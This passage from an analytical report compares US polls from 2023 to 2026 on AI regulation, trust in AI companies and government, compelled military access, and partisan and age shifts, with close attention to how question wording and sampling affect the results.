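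The higher opposition in the Data for Progress survey may come from its wording. Respondents had just read about weapons that kill without human approval, and "unrestricted access" is broader than compliance under emergency laws. The samples may also have contributed, since Data for Progress surveyed likely voters, while ITIF's sample included adults who do not vote and may have weaker opinions on politics.

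### Regulation and government control

In March 2023, voters' net support for a federal AI agency was +35. Three years later, their net agreement with compelled military access to AI companies' technology was −14. A voter who worries about dangerous uses of AI can consistently support the agency and oppose compelled access. A regulator sets limits that companies must observe, for example by requiring tests before they release a model. Compelled access lets the government use a company's technology without the limits the company has set.

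Democrats were the least likely to trust AI companies on safety in the Tavern survey and the most opposed to compelled military access four months later. Republicans were the most likely to trust the companies and the only group to favour it. Opposition to compelled access is therefore not a sign that voters trust AI companies. Distrust of the Trump administration, dislike of autonomous weapons and different attitudes to the armed forces are all better explanations.

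In ITIF's survey, 67 percent said that private technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on the use of their products, even if the government disagrees. This view is also compatible with distrust, since people can think a company should refuse a dangerous request without expecting it to do so when a large contract is at stake.

A better test would be to ask voters whether they would accept the same limit, such as a ban on fully autonomous weapons, if it were set by Congress, the Defense Department or AI companies. Randomly assigning each respondent one version of the question would show how much their answers depended on who set the limit. Repeating the survey under a president of the other party would help separate trust in the government as an institution from trust in whoever leads it.

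### Other surveys in 2026

Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It* includes the February 2026 survey, which found voters more pessimistic about AI and the economy, under a heading about lost faith in AI's economic potential. The survey measured expectations about the technology, so a voter who considers AI companies honest and careful could still expect their products to eliminate jobs.

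Data for Progress also surveyed 447 swing voters between May 15 and June 21, 2026. *The New Republic* reported that regulating AI was among the issues most likely to persuade them to back Democrats. Respondents chose their top three proposals, and Common Dreams noted that a ban on using AI to set prices or wages from personal data was among those they favoured. This suggests that AI regulation can compete with other issues for voters' attention, which a question about support alone cannot show. But the proposal concerns employers and shops as much as AI developers. Someone who fears that a supermarket will use their browsing history to charge them more may have no opinion on whether OpenAI or Google can be trusted to test its own models.

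## How the results compare with AI Policy Institute, Pew and Gallup polls

Pollsters with no ties to progressive politics have also found majorities in favor of AI rules and widespread distrust of AI companies. The size of those majorities varies widely, mostly because pollsters word their questions differently. The differences between the parties have changed since 2023 and have reversed on some questions.

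### The three pollsters

The AI Policy Institute is a think tank that wants public oversight of AI to prevent catastrophes. Its *New Polling* (2026) describes a sister organisation that builds support for AI legislation. The institute surveys voters through web panels, so it does not use probability samples. Pew Research Center takes no policy positions, according to Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), and surveys US adults. It recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses (Anderson and Bishop, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 2025), which makes the panel a probability sample. Gallup, a polling company, also surveys adults and recruits its own panel at random. It ran its AI surveys with Bentley University and with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which studies America's technological competition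 with other countries.

Polling adults rather than voters probably changes most results by only a few points. In Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), which gave results for both groups, 76 percent of adults and 79 percent of registered voters said AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before release.

The definition of an independent may matter more. Pew groups independents who lean towards a party with that party, while the AI Policy Institute lists them separately. In the institute's June 2026 survey, 62 percent of independents leaned towards one party or the other (*AI Crosstabs*, 2026).

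### Awareness of ChatGPT in March 2023

In March 2023, Pew Research Center and Data for Progress both asked people how much they had heard about ChatGPT. Pew surveyed 10,701 adults and published the results in its *American Trends Panel Wave 123 Internet Topline* (2023).

| March 2023 | Heard a lot | Heard nothing at all |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, likely voters | 10% | 55% |
| Pew, adults | 18% | 42% |

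The gap in the right-hand column is 13 points, and sampling error could explain a gap of only about four. Its direction is also unexpected, because people who join web panels should, if anything, know more about new technology than the general public.

Wording may be part of the explanation, since Pew's question described ChatGPT as an AI program used to create text, which could have helped people who had read about it but forgotten the name. Timing may also have contributed. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, the second day of Pew's survey, so anyone Data for Progress interviewed earlier in the month had seen less news coverage. Likely voters are older than adults in general, which would lower awareness, but they also follow the news more closely. Some regular survey-takers also learn that answering "nothing at all" lets them quickly avoid follow-up questions.

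Pew's figure is probably closer to the truth because of how Pew recruits its panel. If Data for Progress's web panel caused much of the gap, its other results could also be off by more than the margin of error suggests. An error of 10 points could erase the 56 percent majority for slowing AI down, but would still leave a large majority for making companies disclose their training data, which 79 percent supported.

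### A federal agency

Two other pollsters asked about a federal AI agency within six months of Data for Progress. YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters on July 18–21, 2023, for the AI Policy Institute's first poll, which the institute published in August with *Poll shows overwhelming concern about risks from AI as new institute launches* (2023). Fifty-six percent supported an agency, 14 percent opposed one and 30 percent were unsure, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. In September, SSRS asked adults whether they would support or oppose "having a federal agency regulate the use of artificial intelligence", without offering a "don't know" option. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023) reported 62 percent in support and 38 percent opposed.

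The Data for Progress shares below are the earlier estimates based on its net figure.

| 2023 survey | Support | Oppose | Don't know | Net | Support among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, March | 58–63% | 23–28% | 10–20% | +35 | 69–72% |
| AI Policy Institute, July | 56% | 14% | 30% | +42 | 80% |
| Vanderbilt, September | 62% | 38% | Not offered | +24 | 62% |

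The AI Policy Institute found the lowest share in support but the highest net support, because so many of its respondents were unsure. If the unsure respondents had split evenly when pressed, the result would have been 71 percent in support and 29 percent opposed. To match Vanderbilt's result, four fifths of them would have had to choose "oppose". Some people with no firm opinion probably do reject a new idea, but it seems unlikely that so many would, so the samples or the wording must explain some of the difference. Data for Progress described the agency's expert staff and its ability to respond quickly, while Vanderbilt's question gave no reason to support an agency.

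The gap between the parties was nearly the same in both surveys. Vanderbilt found 76 percent support among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans, or net support of +52 and +8, a gap of 44 points. Data for Progress had found net support of +63 and +18, a gap of 45 points. Net support was therefore about 10 points lower in both parties in the Vanderbilt survey. Vanderbilt's plain question mentioned no politician, so the way Data for Progress described the proposal probably did not create the gap.

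By June 2026, a related question showed almost no party gap. The AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models. After reading an argument that a law making the office permanent could create "unnecessary bureaucracy", 67 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans supported the law. This suggests that Republican resistance in 2023 had a lot to do with the Biden administration. However, the office already existed and the question emphasised cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the proposal may have worried Republicans less than a new regulator with broad powers would.

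### Slowing AI down

In the July 2023 poll, 72 percent of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8 percent preferred to speed it up, Axios reported. Data for Progress found that 56 percent, 16 points fewer, favored a slowdown at the cost of growth and competitiveness.

The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, which reports results from a later poll of 1,053 people, shows how much wording can change such figures. The poll took place on May 3, almost certainly in 2024. When people could choose only between faster and slower AI progress, 83 percent chose slower. But only 50 percent of the same people agreed that it would be a good thing if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", while 33 percent disagreed and 17 percent were unsure. Someone who wants a little more caution can choose "slower" without wanting AI development to stop, and the first question also had no option for undecided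 people.

Data for Progress's 56 percent is between those two results. Its question proposed slowing AI development, with a stated drawback, but not stopping it. In a more recent poll by AP-NORC, a polling partnership that includes the Associated Press, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). That question measured concern about the pace, which people can have without supporting a law to slow AI down.

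### Trust in technology companies

In the AI Policy Institute's July 2023 poll, 82 percent of voters distrusted technology executives and 13 percent trusted them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development*. In the May wave, 73 percent agreed that "Tech company executives can’t be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry", 14 percent disagreed and 12 percent were not sure. Most of the nine-point drop in distrust came from more people being unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, distrust was 86 percent in July and 84 percent in May.

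The May question may have overstated distrust through agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with a statement whatever its content, especially when they have no strong opinion or want to finish quickly. Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023) used a statement that expressed trust instead. On July 24, 2023, 48 percent of adults agreed that they trusted technology companies to uphold their commitment to develop AI responsibly, and 42 percent disagreed.

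The shares agreeing with the two statements add up to 121 percent, which would be impossible if the statements were exact opposites and everyone answered consistently. Agreement bias may explain some of the excess, but the statements also differed in substance. Several companies had just made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and a person could expect them to keep those promises and still think somebody else should write the rules.

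Tavern Research avoided agreement bias in November 2025 by asking whether voters trusted or distrusted AI companies to prioritise safety adequately. Distrust was still very high, at 70 percent. Agreement bias may also have affected the March 2026 Data for Progress questions on compelled access to AI, which asked people to agree or disagree. If so, it would have raised support for the government's power, and true opposition to compelled access for military use would be higher than the reported 53 percent.

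Other recent surveys show less distrust than Tavern's. Pew found in February 2026 that 59 percent of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that 27 percent trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. Bentley University's *More Americans trust businesses to use AI* gives a 10-point rise from 2023 to 2025, which implies that 21 percent trusted businesses in 2023. Gallup's question covers any business that uses AI, such as a bank or a supermarket, and people may trust those more than the companies that build the most powerful models. Tavern's wording, "adequately prioritize safety", is also a stricter test than using AI responsibly.

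Distrust of AI companies does not mean that people expect the government to do better. Pew's survey used the same scale for both, which allows a comparison that the Data for Progress surveys do not. Sixty-seven percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 59 percent for companies. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) also found that people trusted AI companies more than the federal government to use AI responsibly, although more people distrusted than trusted each.

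### Safety rules and reviews

Support for rules was high in every recent survey, but the alternative on offer made a large difference.

| Choice offered | For rules | For the alternative | Democrats for rules | Independents for rules | Republicans for rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025: keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% | 9% | 88% | 79% | 79% |
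| Tavern, November 2025: required national standards, or companies decide what is safe | 86% | 7% | 87% | 88% | 82% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026: safety requirements for advanced models, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 82% | 74% | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026: formal review before release, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 76% | 63% | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026: government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 67% | 57% | 61% |

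Tavern's question and the last one in the table are about much the same choice. Both were put to likely voters on web panels, seven months apart. Support for government standards was 24 points lower in the second survey. The AI Policy Institute first told respondents that some people think companies should lead because they "understand the technology best", and specified that the government would evaluate whether companies met the standards. Tavern gave no argument for leaving the decision to companies. Opinion may have changed a little between the surveys, but the wording probably explains most of the difference.

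Vigers and Lall reported in Gallup's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent wanted the government to "maintain" rules, but noted that Gallup did not ask which ones. Someone who wants no new laws could choose that answer. The result is therefore weaker evidence of support for new legislation than the AI Policy Institute's 68 percent, even though the number is higher.

The AI Policy Institute's highest figures come from agree-or-disagree statements without opposing arguments. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 84 and 82 percent agreed with two similar statements about keeping control of AI. The institute's eight questions on federal oversight, which offered an alternative or an opposing argument, drew 59 to 78 percent support. An off switch may be more popular than a government review, but people's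 tendency to agree with statements probably also raised the higher figures.

Wording also changed the party pattern within the June 2026 survey. In the forced choice shown above, 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs. When an earlier question described a formal review as something "White House officials" were considering, 64 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans supported it. As the Miami Herald noted, the survey took place just over a week after President Trump signed an order asking companies to submit models for voluntary review. Ninety-four percent of the Democrats in the sample disapproved of Trump's performance, and many of them probably liked the review less when they associated it with his administration.

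AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) called partisan differences "negligible" and said the widest gap was 11 points, on export controls. Its crosstabs show wider gaps of 12 points on the drug-style review and 17 points on a choice between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, where 73 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans chose the ban. Majorities of both parties supported the main safety proposals, but Democrats often supported them more strongly.

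Americans also seem to prefer outside experts to either companies or officials. Vigers and Lall found that 72 percent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48 percent wanted the government to do so and 37 percent wanted each company to. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people most trusted independent experts to regulate AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The 2024 Data for Progress question about requiring third-party tests before public funding may have reached 73 percent support partly because it called for outside testers.

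### Changes by party and age

Pew has repeated several questions over time, so its results can show whether the party patterns in the older Data for Progress surveys still hold. The confidence figures come from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), and the concern figures from Anderson and Bishop.

| Pew surveys of adults | Democrats | Republicans |
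|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI, 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| More concerned than excited about AI, June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Little or no confidence in companies, 2024 | 59% | 60% |
| Little or no confidence in companies, February 2026 | 65% | 53% |
| Little or no confidence in government regulation, 2024 | 54% | 70% |
| Little or no confidence in government regulation, February 2026 | 74% | 61% |

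In 2023 Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats were. In the Data for Progress survey that March, slightly more Republicans than Democrats supported a slowdown, which fits this pattern, though the difference could be due to chance. Concern then rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 61 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited.

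Trust in companies changed in a similar way. In the AI Policy Institute's May wave, 80 percent of Republicans and 72 percent of Democrats said technology executives could not be trusted, though sampling error could explain that gap. In Tavern's November 2025 survey, distrust was 58 percent among Republicans and 78 percent among Democrats. Gallup also found that Republicans were the most trusting group in 2026, although their trust in businesses had fallen from 41 to 35 percent in a year. The three pollsters used different questions and samples, so their agreement is good evidence that Democrats are now the more distrustful party.

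The largest reversal is in confidence in the government. Pew asked its question once under Biden and once under Trump, and the share of Democrats with little or no confidence rose by 20 points between the two polls, while the Republican share fell by nine. Trust in a government regulator depends on who is in office, so the 45-point party gap that Data for Progress found for a federal agency in 2023 is a poor guide to how the parties would answer the same question today.

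Democrats still support regulation despite their loss of confidence. Navigator Research found that 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation in October 2026. A person who thinks the government is doing too little has a reason both to doubt its effectiveness and to ask for stricter rules.

Republicans also make an exception for AI. In the Demand Progress toplines of the Tavern survey, 61 percent of Republicans worried that the government would regulate business too much, and 25 percent that it would regulate too little. On AI, 62 percent worried about too little regulation and 24 percent about too much. In an April 2025 Pew report, 55 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats were more concerned about too little regulation of AI, according to Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*. Both figures were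 seven points higher in Tavern's survey, so the gap between the parties was nine points in both polls.

Differences by age may be changing as well. Data for Progress found in June 2024 that voters under 45 were much keener on AI features than older voters. Gallup's 2026 survey found that 47 percent of adults aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 27 percent in 2024 and higher than the 39 percent among all adults. Yet in the AI Policy Institute's survey from the same year, voters aged 18 to 34 were the least worried group, with 41 percent more concerned than excited, compared with 73 percent of those aged 65 and over. The surveys may differ because young people who join web panels like technology more than other young people do, or because young people enjoy using AI but think it harms society.
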